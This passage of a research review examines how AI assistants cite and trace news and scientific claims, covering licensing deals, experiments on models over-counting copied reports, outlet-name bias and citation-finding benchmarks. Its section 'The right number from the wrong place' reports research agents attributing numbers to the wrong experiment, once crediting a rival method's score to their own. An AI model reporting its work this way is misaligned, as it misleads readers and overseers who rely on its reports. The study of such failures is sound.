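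ChatGPT seldom used news reports, which can contain nearly all the useful evidence about whether a council's consultation was fair. Suppose 80% of consultations are fair, and councils call their consultation fair 95% of the time when it was and 90% of the time when it wasn't. The council's statement then raises the probability of fairness only from 0.80 to 0.81. Suppose also that a reporter who looks into it would publish evidence of a problem 60% of the time if the consultation was unfair and 5% of the time if it was fair. Such an article would lower the probability from 0.81 to 0.26.

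Searchable's percentages can't show how often this happens, because they mix questions about local events with questions about council decisions and don't separate original reporting from rewritten press releases. A better audit would start with local stories in which a reporter found something the official record omitted, then measure how often the assistant cites those stories when asked about their subjects. An assistant that missed most of them would have a serious fault, even if official sites were the best source for every other question.

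More people will meet this problem as they get their news from assistants. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that a fifth of British adults now do so. Local reporting could also shrink further, because newspapers, unlike councils, often depend on visitors to their websites for income. Xu and colleagues found advertising on at least half of the pages that Google's AI summaries cited, and they cite a field experiment in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Citing local newspapers more often would help readers check a council's account, but it would bring the papers little money unless readers followed the links or the AI companies paid.

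A sensible rule would be to cite the official record for what a public body decided or said, and to search for independent reporting as well if the user asks whether the body acted properly. This adds one search on a minority of questions. If that search finds nothing, the assistant should not take it as evidence that the body acted properly, because many towns may have no reporters left to investigate.

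### Paywalls, blocked crawlers and licences

Assistants fail to cite some original sources because they can't read them. When a publisher blocks an assistant's crawler, the assistant can still read copies on other sites, so blocking can make it more likely to cite a copy. *USA Today* was blocking ChatGPT's crawler during the Tow Center's second test, and ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News version of a *USA Today* article. The plagiarised whale article is a worse case, because the *New York Times* had no agreement with the site that received the credit.

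Blocks don't always work, either, because crawlers can ignore a robots.txt file. Perplexity's paid version identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from articles that its crawler was not supposed to read, and the free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles. The researchers suspected that Perplexity had ignored the publisher's wishes, but noted that it might have found the information on other sites.

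Publishers faced a harder choice with Google. During Xu and colleagues' study, the controls for keeping pages out of AI summaries also affected how those pages appeared in ordinary search. A newspaper that used them to keep an investigation from being summarised risked losing search visitors. Publishers who took that risk would be missing from the study, so its list of cited sites shows only which sources Google chose from those available to it.

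An assistant can still cite a paywalled original if the claim is in the opening lines that crawlers can read. Xu and colleagues found paywalls on only 262 of the cited pages, under 1%. That could mean Google avoids such pages, or that few subscription sites write about trending sports stories.

Licensing deals are meant to solve the access problem for the publishers that sign them. OpenAI says its agreements let ChatGPT show selected summaries and excerpts from partners' articles, with links. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT search*, named partners including the Associated Press, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, and stated that any publisher could choose to appear. Partners seemed to have an early advantage. When a journalist at the media institute Poynter searched for election news on 1 November 2024, only 32 of the first 100 links came from newsrooms without an OpenAI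 deal (Poynter, 2024).

More recent figures show the same pattern. *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an analysis by two companies, Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, of 129.3 million citations. News pages from publishers with OpenAI deals averaged 10.2 ChatGPT citations each in June 2026, compared with 6.9 for pages from other publishers. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no such advantage on those companies' products.

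The deals may not be the reason, since OpenAI has mostly signed large English-language publishers, which assistants might cite more often anyway. The average also covers only pages with at least one citation, so it doesn't show whether a licensed article is more likely to be cited at all. Nearly half of the citations to licensed publishers were for product reviews, buying guides and "best of" lists, where the question of who broke a story rarely arises.

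A deal does not guarantee a correct link. The *San Francisco Chronicle* was covered by its owner's agreement with OpenAI and allowed the crawler, but in the 2025 test ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the newspaper and gave no link for that one. *Time*, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.

Access can also distort which publishers an assistant cites. *Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, reports that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. This count alone can't show whether the BBC's pages were unavailable, ranked too low or passed over when the model chose its citations.

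The most troubling case for tracing is a small newspaper that breaks a story but blocks AI crawlers and has no licensing deal with the AI company. A large publisher that has a deal rewrites the story, and the assistant cites the rewrite. If the rewrite names the newspaper, the assistant can still say that the newspaper first reported the story, link to the rewrite, and explain that it couldn't open the original.

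## Controlled experiments: how models weigh copies and source types

Audits of deployed assistants can't show why an assistant cited the large publisher's rewrite instead of the small newspaper's investigation. The rewrite may have ranked higher, matched the question better, appeared on a famous site or agreed with three other pages. Researchers can separate these explanations by writing the evidence themselves and changing one feature at a time. In an early example from 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein studied how a text's relevance and style affect whether language models accept its claims, but they didn't study the effect of who published it. Later experiments have tested the effects of the source's name and the number of copies.

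### How models rank types of source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families conflicting information about people, buildings, companies and events. All of these were invented, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Each of the 7,440 test cases consisted of two tables about the same subject, identical except for one value.

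The sources were invented too. A table might come from the civil registry of an imaginary country, a newspaper called the Herald in an imaginary town, a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505, or a private person. The model had to choose between the two values, and the researchers read off the probability it gave to each. They then calculated

preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

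Suppose one table lists Sarah Kim as an architect and another lists her as an engineer. With no sources named, a model gives "architect" a probability of 0.55. When the architect table is attributed to a newspaper and the other to a social media user, the probability rises to 0.70, so the preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of anything that already made "architect" more likely. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour an answer based on its position.

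All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". In their combined ranking, government came first, then newspapers, with private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government and newspapers above private people and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

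This ranking is a reasonable default for Sarah Kim's date of birth, which a civil registry should have on record. It would work less well for Marlbeck's filing, which is on a government website but contains the lender's own estimate. Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking suits every subject. They mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

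Asking a model which source it finds more credible does not reliably predict its choices. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences went in the same direction as their behaviour and were usually stronger, but in 38 they went significantly in the opposite direction.

The models also seldom declined to choose, even though two equally plausible tables from unknown sources give little basis for an answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 13%. Even with this option, 11 models still ranked the sources in the same order.

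### Repeated text or a real majority

To see whether numbers could outweigh credibility, Schuster and colleagues set the weakest type of source against the strongest. One table came from a government agency, and the conflicting information came from social media users in one of three arrangements:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 points |
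| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |

Earlier studies found that models tend to choose the majority's answer. But in most such tests the majority also supplies more text, so a model could be responding to either. When two social media users were named above a single table, they outnumbered the government without any text being repeated, and the models still favoured the government's answer. When one user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, even though there was no majority. Most of the apparent preference for the majority was therefore a response to repeated text.

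The last row should be zero by the odds calculation, because the repeated table is a blind copy. How much a second user should count depends on whether that user gathered the information separately, which isn't stated in the prompt. But the first two rows should at least be equal, since two users agree in both. The gap of nearly 28 points between them comes only from the layout.

Most models favoured a table shown twice without a source over one shown once with a source. If a search for Marlbeck's losses returned the official filing once and three copies of the finance website's "$14 million", models like these might well choose the wrong figure, even though they would have favoured the filing if each had appeared once. Telling the models to disregard repetition weakened its effect but usually did not restore their original ranking.

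The experiment was deliberately artificial. The models read short tables of evidence and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning step by step. An assistant that can compare pages at length might notice that two are identical. The models tested are also at least a generation older than those in today's assistants.

### Copies as confirmations

Metales and colleagues came closer to the situation of an assistant reading the news. They gave four LLM judges claims about invented people, together with short reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. None of the judges accepted more than 1% of these claims without a report. With reports, they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates, as they had nothing else to go on. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted:

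| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
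| Three copies and a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies and a provenance table | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Three copies were far more persuasive than one report for the two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4. Llama 3.2 changed its answer from false to true on 52 of the 80 claims and never changed in the other direction. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, which left little room for copies to increase acceptance.

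These percentages count answers and don't measure how confident a model was. If a model judged every claim 45% likely to be true after one report and 55% likely after three, its acceptance rate would go from zero to 100%. Some increase can be justified when nobody says how the outlets got the story, since some editors may have checked it.

The note removes most of that justification. It told the judge that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source, so the acceptance rate should have returned to about the level for one report. For Llama 3.2 and phi4, it barely moved. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell too far, to zero for both true and false claims, although the model had accepted about 64% of each after a single report without a note. An assistant that reacted this way would reject an accurate agency story because many newspapers had reprinted it.

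Part of that overreaction came from giving the model only two possible answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note and for 89% of claims with one report and no note. The two situations call for roughly the same answer, and the model now treated them similarly. Three copies without a note still raised the share of "True" answers from 11% to 59%.

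The provenance table listed each report's outlet and original source, which was the same numbered wire story for all three, but gave the judge no instructions on how to use this information. The table worked better than the note for Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and about equally well for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while neither affected phi4. An assistant's software could produce such a table from agency credits or signed file histories, where they exist.

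Reports with different wordings are a harder test because they could come from separate reporting or from rewrites of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro discounted exact copies somewhat, accepting 76% of false claims when the three reports were identical, but it accepted all of them when the wordings differed. When a note identified the reports as rewrites of one story, it accepted 36%, whereas phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted nearly all of them. Llama 3.2 was more easily persuaded by identical text than by different wordings. A false note saying that identical copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any model.

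The outlets named as sources also affected whether models accepted a claim. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets rather than to the repeated text. Attributing the copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News did not increase acceptance, and phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claims less often, perhaps because rival news organisations rarely publish exactly the same words.

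The fall in acceptance between three copies and ten is harder to explain. Prompt length alone doesn't account for it, at least for phi4, which accepted 93% when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. Some of phi4's answers ran out of space before reaching a verdict, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate for ten copies only from 50% to 61%.

Copies have a larger effect on claims about invented people than on claims about familiar subjects. When a false claim contradicted something the models had learned in training, three copies raised phi4's acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%. Three copies of a genuine update to an old fact had a similarly small effect, raising acceptance from 5% to 20%. News is mostly about things a model did not learn in training, so the results for invented people may be the better guide to how models handle searches for recent news.

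### Newer models and the correct calculation

Neither experiment has an exact right answer, because the prompts don't say how reliable the sources are. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) included this information in its prompts and tested much newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The models had to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no fact. Two sources each produced three reports on it, and each report had a 0.65 probability of being right. The reports from one source could be wrong for two reasons, like newspaper reports of a press conference. The speaker may be mistaken, which affects every report, or a single reporter may mishear. If three reporters agree, they probably all heard correctly, but the speaker could still be wrong.

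The researchers varied the balance between these two kinds of error and told the models what it was. If all the errors come from reporters, three matching reports are worth three independent ones. If they all come from the speaker, three are worth only one. The table shows the values between these extremes, along with the resulting probability for someone who starts at even odds and sees three matching reports from one source:

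| Correlation between the reports | Independent reports that three are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Counting each source once is correct only in the last row. When the researchers instructed models to do this at a correlation of zero, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol complied exactly in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to being wrong by about 21 percentage points. The rule itself produces almost exactly this much error, so the models' answers without the instruction must have been close to perfect.

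The instruction made Haiku 5.5 less accurate at a correlation of zero and more accurate at a correlation of one, where it reduced the squared error by 0.030. Counting once is the right method in the second case, so Haiku's answers without the instruction must typically have been off by at least 17 points, probably because it counted copies more than once. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule's answer in only 165 of 744 cases at a correlation of zero, but its accuracy improved slightly.

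So at least two recent models can combine reports correctly when told exactly how those reports depend on one another. A web search doesn't provide that information. An assistant with three articles about Marlbeck has to work out whether the reporters shared a source, and this experiment didn't test whether models can do that.

### When repetition has little effect

Repetition had a different effect in experiments on arithmetic. Kawada and Kellis asked models to solve problems such as 4 × 28 + 15 and showed them a wrong answer attributed to a calculator or a user. They measured how much this changed the odds of the models giving the wrong answer rather than the right one.

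In Llama 3.1 8B, one false calculator reading typically multiplied the odds in favour of the wrong answer by about five million. The total effect of two, four or eight identical readings stayed within a factor of three of the effect of one. If the model had counted the second reading as new evidence, the odds would have grown by another factor of about five million. Eight other models also largely discounted identical repeats, although in one of them, Gemma 4 E4B, the effect kept growing slowly.

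When two distinct messages agreed, such as a tool result and a sentence from the user, the second still had an effect, but a smaller one than it would have had alone. The shortfall was about 40% to 70% of the first message's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. Independent messages should get no discount, because their effects should add up on that scale. But a user who gives the same number as the calculator may have read it off the calculator, so some discount is sensible.

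The contrast with the social media tables probably has several causes. A model can do arithmetic but has no knowledge of an invented person. The repeated calculator reading had no competing source, whereas the repeated table competed with a government one. The first reading had also shifted the odds so far that further readings were hardly needed. None of these studies varied such features one at a time, so they don't establish that models always count copies or always discount them.

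The arithmetic results also show that a source and the model itself can be dependent. The researchers found the wrong answer that each model most often gave unaided, then had the calculator report it. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own usual mistake 65% of the time, compared with 7% for comparable wrong answers it seldom gave. Giving more credit to an answer that already seemed likely is reasonable if the source and the model make their errors independently, but it is double counting if those errors have the same cause. For example, a model that had absorbed "$14 million" from the finance website during training and then found the same page in a search would have only one reason to believe the figure, although it would seem to have two.

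All nine models in the main arithmetic tests also adopted wrong answers more often when the answers were labeled as coming from a tool rather than a user. Users could close part of that gap by mentioning a calculator. In every model, "My calculator showed" the value was more persuasive than "I believe the answer is" the value, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points, even though nothing in the prompt showed that a calculator had been used. A web page that falsely calls itself the original filing might benefit in the same way, although the experiment did not test web pages.

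### Recognising a shared source and then ignoring it

A model can identify two documents as having a common source and still count that source twice. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) showed this with real medical papers. In one case, the researchers first gave the model the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine-prevention drug erenumab. They then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

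When asked which of the two additions came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 answered correctly in all ten attempts. But when asked in separate conversations to assess the evidence for the drug with the later STRIVE analysis added, it marked that paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same thing happened with a drug for asthma and a class of drugs for kidney disease.

Three cases are a small sample, and repeating each one showed only that the model was consistent on it. Smaller models gave mixed results. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 identified the independent trial in five of ten attempts, no better than guessing, so they failed earlier, at the identification step.

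Unlike a copied newspaper story, the later STRIVE paper has its own title and may contain new results, which a reader should use. But it can't show that the drug works in a second group of patients. Near-duplicate detection would miss the connection between the papers because the wording is different, but the trial's registration number reveals it. So for drug trials, the information needed to count sources properly is often available. GPT-5.5 could use this information to answer a direct question, but applied it when weighing the evidence only if the prompt told it to group papers by trial.

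Kawada and Kellis found an even wider gap between checking and using in logic puzzles. They gave Qwen3-32B proposed solutions that broke the rules. The model rejected every one when asked to check it, then adopted them all when asked to solve the puzzle. So even if a model can say which of two documents is the original, that is not good evidence that its answers will rely on the original.

### Preferences for named outlets and sites

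Invented sources isolate the effect of a source's type, but real outlets have reputations that models pick up in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets over others, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

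The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that sets articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. Each model had to pick one of three articles. Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names than when they could not. Swapping the names shifted the choices too, and models chose an article from a right-leaning outlet more often when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and in some cases increased the imbalance.

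Simple exposure doesn't seem to explain these preferences. The researchers counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high.

Some of the models' preferences match the sources' real expertise. When choosing seminar readings, models picked papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health, and 19% of the time for computer vision. Other preferences are hard to defend. Some models rated an outlet differently if the prompt gave its age in years instead of its founding date. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model that is swayed by the form of a name can overlook a genuine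 source, and Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this by imitating a trusted name.

These models were mostly small or from 2025 and earlier, and they chose from short lists that the researchers had prepared. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on live web searches. The models searched for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests. Another model judged how many of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing where the result came from. The researchers could then compare equally suitable results at the same position in the list.

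Every model favoured some sites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer. Some comparisons were between two results, only one of which met an extra requirement. When models picked just one result, the typical model chose the worse one 68% of the time if it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a site the model tended to avoid. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% with two neutral sites. Site names were at least partly responsible, because hiding them weakened the preferences, and putting a favoured site's name on the same result made models choose it more often.

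Song and colleagues traced part of the effect to missing information. If a search result doesn't show whether a hotel has parking, the model may rely on the site's name instead. Adding the missing detail reduced the name's influence. Something similar could happen with news, because a short search extract seldom shows whether the reporter interviewed anyone or rewrote an agency story, which leaves the outlet's name as the main clue.

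That clue can lead a model away from the original source. A model that favours well-known outlets would choose a famous publisher's rewrite over a small newspaper's original story, even if both pages were in its search results and equally easy to read. None of these experiments tested that choice directly. A suitable test would show a model both articles, swap the outlet names, and vary whether the rewrite credits the newspaper. If the model kept choosing whichever article carried the famous name, even when the rewrite stated who had reported the story first, its preference for well-known outlets would be overriding the information that tracing depends on.

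## Performance tests: can assistants find the origin when asked?

Researchers who study how models weigh copies usually supply the documents, but an assistant that traces a claim has to find them first. Yi Zhang, Zachary Ives and Dan Roth formally defined this problem in 2020. They represented a claim's history as a *provenance graph*, which records where the claim may have come from and how it changed on the way. For the $14 million figure, the graph would run from the finance website back to the agency's story and then to Marlbeck's filing, and mark the step where the digits changed.

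Building such a graph takes several skills, and an assistant can be good at one and bad at another:

| Skill | What the assistant starts with | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a named document | "Marlbeck's March filing to its regulator" | Some, mostly with news articles |
| Finding an unnamed document | "A lender expects to lose $41 million" | Good ones for scientific papers |
| Following a chain of several steps | A blog post that credits a newspaper, which credits an agency | Apparently none |
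| Recognising that no origin can be found | A claim whose trail ends at a page with no source | Apparently none |

The Tow Center's excerpt tests come closest to measuring the first skill. Most academic work has gone into the second.

### Naming the paper behind a sentence

In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) removed a reference from each of 130 passages from machine learning papers and asked models to name the missing paper. In one example, the passage mentions a database of 10,297 papers from a particular conference, and the model has to identify the work that introduced it. The researchers picked the passages by hand because, in four older collections, an average of only 21% of passages pointed clearly to one paper without giving away the answer.

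Twenty experts, allowed two minutes per passage, found 69.7% of the papers the passages cited. Models without a search engine found 4.2% to 18.5%. GPT-4o found 35.3% when it could search for papers and read them. The test was especially hard for GPT-4o because the researchers had removed 124 passages whose sources it could name from memory. A later model, o1-preview, found 61.3% with search, but it found 38.7% without it, so recall accounted for much of its score.

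The analysis of 50 of GPT-4o's failures is the most useful result for tracing. In half of them, the model misread the passage, and in another 32% it chose a paper that only roughly matched. In the remaining 18%, it found a mention of the right paper in another paper, but answered with the paper containing the mention. An assistant makes the same mistake when it reads a newspaper story that mentions Marlbeck's filing and cites the newspaper instead of the filing.

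The system in *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) nearly matched the human score. It could search inside the text of papers and retrieve the sentences around the passage. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, it found 68.1% of the CiteME papers. A higher score is possible, though. When Press and colleagues gave the same passages to a second expert, at least one of the two was right 93% of the time. The system did much worse outside computer science. With another model, Kimi-K2, it found 60% of the CiteME papers but only 28% of those in a set of 20 biomedical passages.

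A newer test, in *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses 299 passages from computer science papers published in 2025. Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 72%, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 64%. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which might well do better.

This test also separates two ways to fail. GPT-5.4-mini's searches brought up the right paper 70.9% of the time, and it then chose that paper in 89.8% of cases:

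0.709 × 0.898 = 0.637

About four in five of the system's failures happened because the right paper never appeared in its search results. When the right text is among the candidates, even simple software does well. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), a standard word-matching formula ranked the correct supporting passage first 69% of the time and language models did so 51% to 76% of the time, compared with 3% expected from random guessing.

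This test is easier than searching the open web, because the researchers kept a passage only if a simple query made from its own words returned the right paper among the top 20 results. A program that searched for the passage's first eight significant words and took the top result scored 35%.

All these tests also treat the paper that the author cited as the right answer. If the author cited a review or the wrong paper, a model that found the true origin would be marked wrong. *ReCite* (2026) sets a harder citation task, on which the best system's F1 score was 39% when only the authors' own choices counted and 55% when other suitable papers counted too. F1 combines how many of a system's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found. The looser rule is fairer to a model that is looking for papers that support a claim, but it doesn't test whether the model found the origin.

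### From a social media post to the study

CheckThat! is an annual competition in automated fact-checking. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 4 on Scientific Web Discourse* (Hafid, Kartal and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its tasks, which uses 15,699 posts from X. Each post mentions a Covid-19 paper without linking to it, and the software has to find that paper among 7,718 candidates.

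One post credits a Monash University study in the journal *Antiviral Research* with showing that a single dose of ivermectin could stop the coronavirus growing in cell culture. Another says the Pfizer vaccine is 90% effective against the Delta variant and AstraZeneca's is 70% effective. The abstract of the source paper gives 88% and 67%, so a search for the exact numbers in the post would not find it.

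The organisers of the CheckThat! Lab want the particular study behind a post, not just any relevant evidence. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) explain in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* that there may be no published evidence against a false claim. Fact-checkers then have to judge the study's quality and check whether the post represents it accurately.

Each system returns a ranked list, and its score for a post is one divided by the position of the right paper, or zero if the paper isn't in the top five. The average over all posts is the *mean reciprocal rank*. Suppose a system handles four posts:

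| Position of the right paper | Score |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.5 |
| 5th | 0.2 |
| Not in the top five | 0 |

The mean is 1.7/4, or 0.425, about the same as the organisers' word-matching baseline in 2025 (0.43). The best of 30 teams scored 0.68. Most teams used a fast method to pick candidates and a slower model to rank them.

The 2026 task added posts in German and French and had 10,000 candidate papers, all described in English. Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*, describe the system that came first among 37 teams, with an average of 0.763. They measured the contribution of each stage on a separate set of posts:

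| Stage | Mean reciprocal rank afterwards |
|---|---|
| An embedding model narrows 10,000 papers to 100 | 0.639 |
| A second model scores each of the 100 against the post | 0.742 |
| A much larger model, Kimi-K2.6, picks one of the top ten | 0.765 |

A score of 0.763 means that the system's first choice was right between 53% and 76% of the time, because a post can still earn up to half a point when the right paper isn't first. The best score on English posts has risen from 0.68 to 0.78 since 2025. This improvement is probably real, because word matching scored about 0.43 on English posts in both years, which suggests that the two sets were about equally hard.

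The last stage picks the paper that best *supports* the post, but a post can misrepresent the study it came from. For example, a post might say that a Stanford study proves vaccines don't work, when the study actually found that one vaccine worked less well in children. A model looking for support would have a reason to reject the right paper. The average doesn't show this weakness, even though such posts most need checking. It would be safer to find the study the post is about first, and then compare the two.

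The competition also guarantees that the answer is in the pool, as if an assistant were given 10,000 regulatory filings and told that Marlbeck's was among them.

### The right number from the wrong place

An assistant that finds a document containing the right number has not necessarily found the number's origin. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by AI agents that run their own experiments. In the benchmark they used, nine agents each attempted fifteen open scientific problems, and all the files the agents produced were available. The numbers in an agent's paper originate in its result files, so the researchers could check whether each number came from the experiment the paper described.

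The researchers labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were reported results. The right experiment supported 158 of these but not the other 53. Only six were missing from the files, while the other 47 were there but belonged to something else. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers have a wrong source rather than no source.

One paper reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match for that number was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. In another, an agent credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was trying to beat.

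The obvious automatic check, searching the files for the number, accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. When the researchers slightly altered real numbers, 88% of the altered ones still matched something. False matches are common because the files contain so many numbers. If a folder holds 20,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, any three-digit decimal, such as 0.417, will turn up about 20 times by chance.

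The same thing could happen with Marlbeck. Suppose the lender's filing also says it spent $14 million on branch repairs. An assistant that searched the filing for "$14 million" to check the finance website's figure would find a match and wrongly confirm the loss.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. It also tries nearby false values to see whether they match just as well. People judged that 78 of the 85 numbers it approved had the right source, but it approved only about a third of the numbers it should have.

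Claude Opus 5.5 had the opposite weakness. When shown each number with the three most likely matches, it recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 from the wrong source. When the model and the checker both accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases, so using them together looks sensible. These results come from one benchmark, and the share of wrong sources could differ for news or company filings.

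Research agents that cite web pages have a similar problem. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues found in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) that the agents' links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the agents' statements matched those pages much less often. Accuracy fell further as the agents made more tool calls. This is a concern for tracing because it takes extra searches, and an assistant could reach a better page and still misreport it.

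### Chains and dead ends

None of these tests requires an assistant to follow a claim through several documents. CheckThat! systems go directly from the post to the paper, even if the person who wrote the post had read only a newspaper's account of the paper. Wang and colleagues found no test of the complete provenance chain among the benchmarks catalogued in their survey. The chain they meant covers an agent's own run, from the evidence it collected to the answer it gave, and is shorter than a claim's history on the web.

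Some tests cover single links in that shorter chain. *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model could name which of its own tool results supported each sentence it wrote. A model trained for the task reached 94%. But good scores on single steps can hide poor results over a whole chain. If an assistant completes each step 90% of the time and its failures are unrelated, it completes a four-step chain only 66% of the time.

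A test of whether assistants can trace a claim through a chain of sources would not be hard to build. Sumner and colleagues' collection links news stories to press releases and press releases to papers, so the right answer at each step is known. Researchers could give an assistant a news story and record which source it stops at, including cases in which the press release changed the claim.

Tests should also include claims whose origin can't be found, because an assistant that always names a source will sometimes name a false one. Every quotation in the Tow Center's tests had an origin, so they can't measure what an assistant does when there is none to find. When Choi and colleagues ran *CiteGuard* repeatedly on the same passage, hiding the papers it had already chosen, the system sometimes declined to name another once the only suitable paper was gone. Researchers could test this deliberately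 by hiding the origin from the search engine and counting how often the assistant offers a substitute.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed search that a claim has no origin. Suppose 10% of claims have no findable origin, and an assistant finds the origin of the others 70% of the time. Out of 100 claims, it would find no origin for those 10 and for 27 of the other 90. If it reported that all 37 had no source, it would be wrong about 27 of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise found that most of the numbers their checker failed to approve did have a proper source.

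Models can also reject the correct origin when it is shown to them. When Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the abstract of the correct paper and asked whether it was the missing citation, the model accepted it only 17% of the time. With the full text, it accepted the paper 36% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a fair test would still have to mix claims that have an origin with claims that don't, and penalise both missing a real origin and naming a false one.

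Puy and colleagues' irrigation figures would suit such a test, because many of their citation trails end at a document that gives the number without any data. In those cases, the assistant should name the last document in the trail and say that it gives no source. Saying only "I couldn't find the origin" would be honest, but it would leave the reader to repeat the search.

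## Intervention studies: prompts, filters and training

If an assistant stops at a newspaper story instead of looking for the filing it is based on, its developer can rewrite its instructions, filter the pages it reads or train it further. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly to make models more accurate or harder to fool, rather than to make them trace claims to their original source.

### Instructions

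Instructions are the easiest thing to change. In June 2025, Anthropic's engineers reported that testers had noticed early versions of the company's research agents choosing content farms (sites that mass-produce articles to rank well in searches) over more authoritative pages that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. The engineers added guidance on source quality to the prompts and said it helped, but gave no figures. That guidance didn't specifically address originality, and a good source isn't always the original one. The search instructions that users extracted from Claude the same year were more specific, with a line about favouring original sources, such as company blogs, research papers and government sites, over aggregators. It is unclear how much that line changes what Claude cites.

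Schuster and colleagues tested an instruction on the models that had switched to a social media user's answer when the table giving that answer appeared twice. They told the models to identify the sources behind each answer and assess their credibility, and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." The instruction usually didn't restore the models' original ranking, but it reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than the effect of two users who each had a copy. This difference makes sense because only a second user could be adding evidence.

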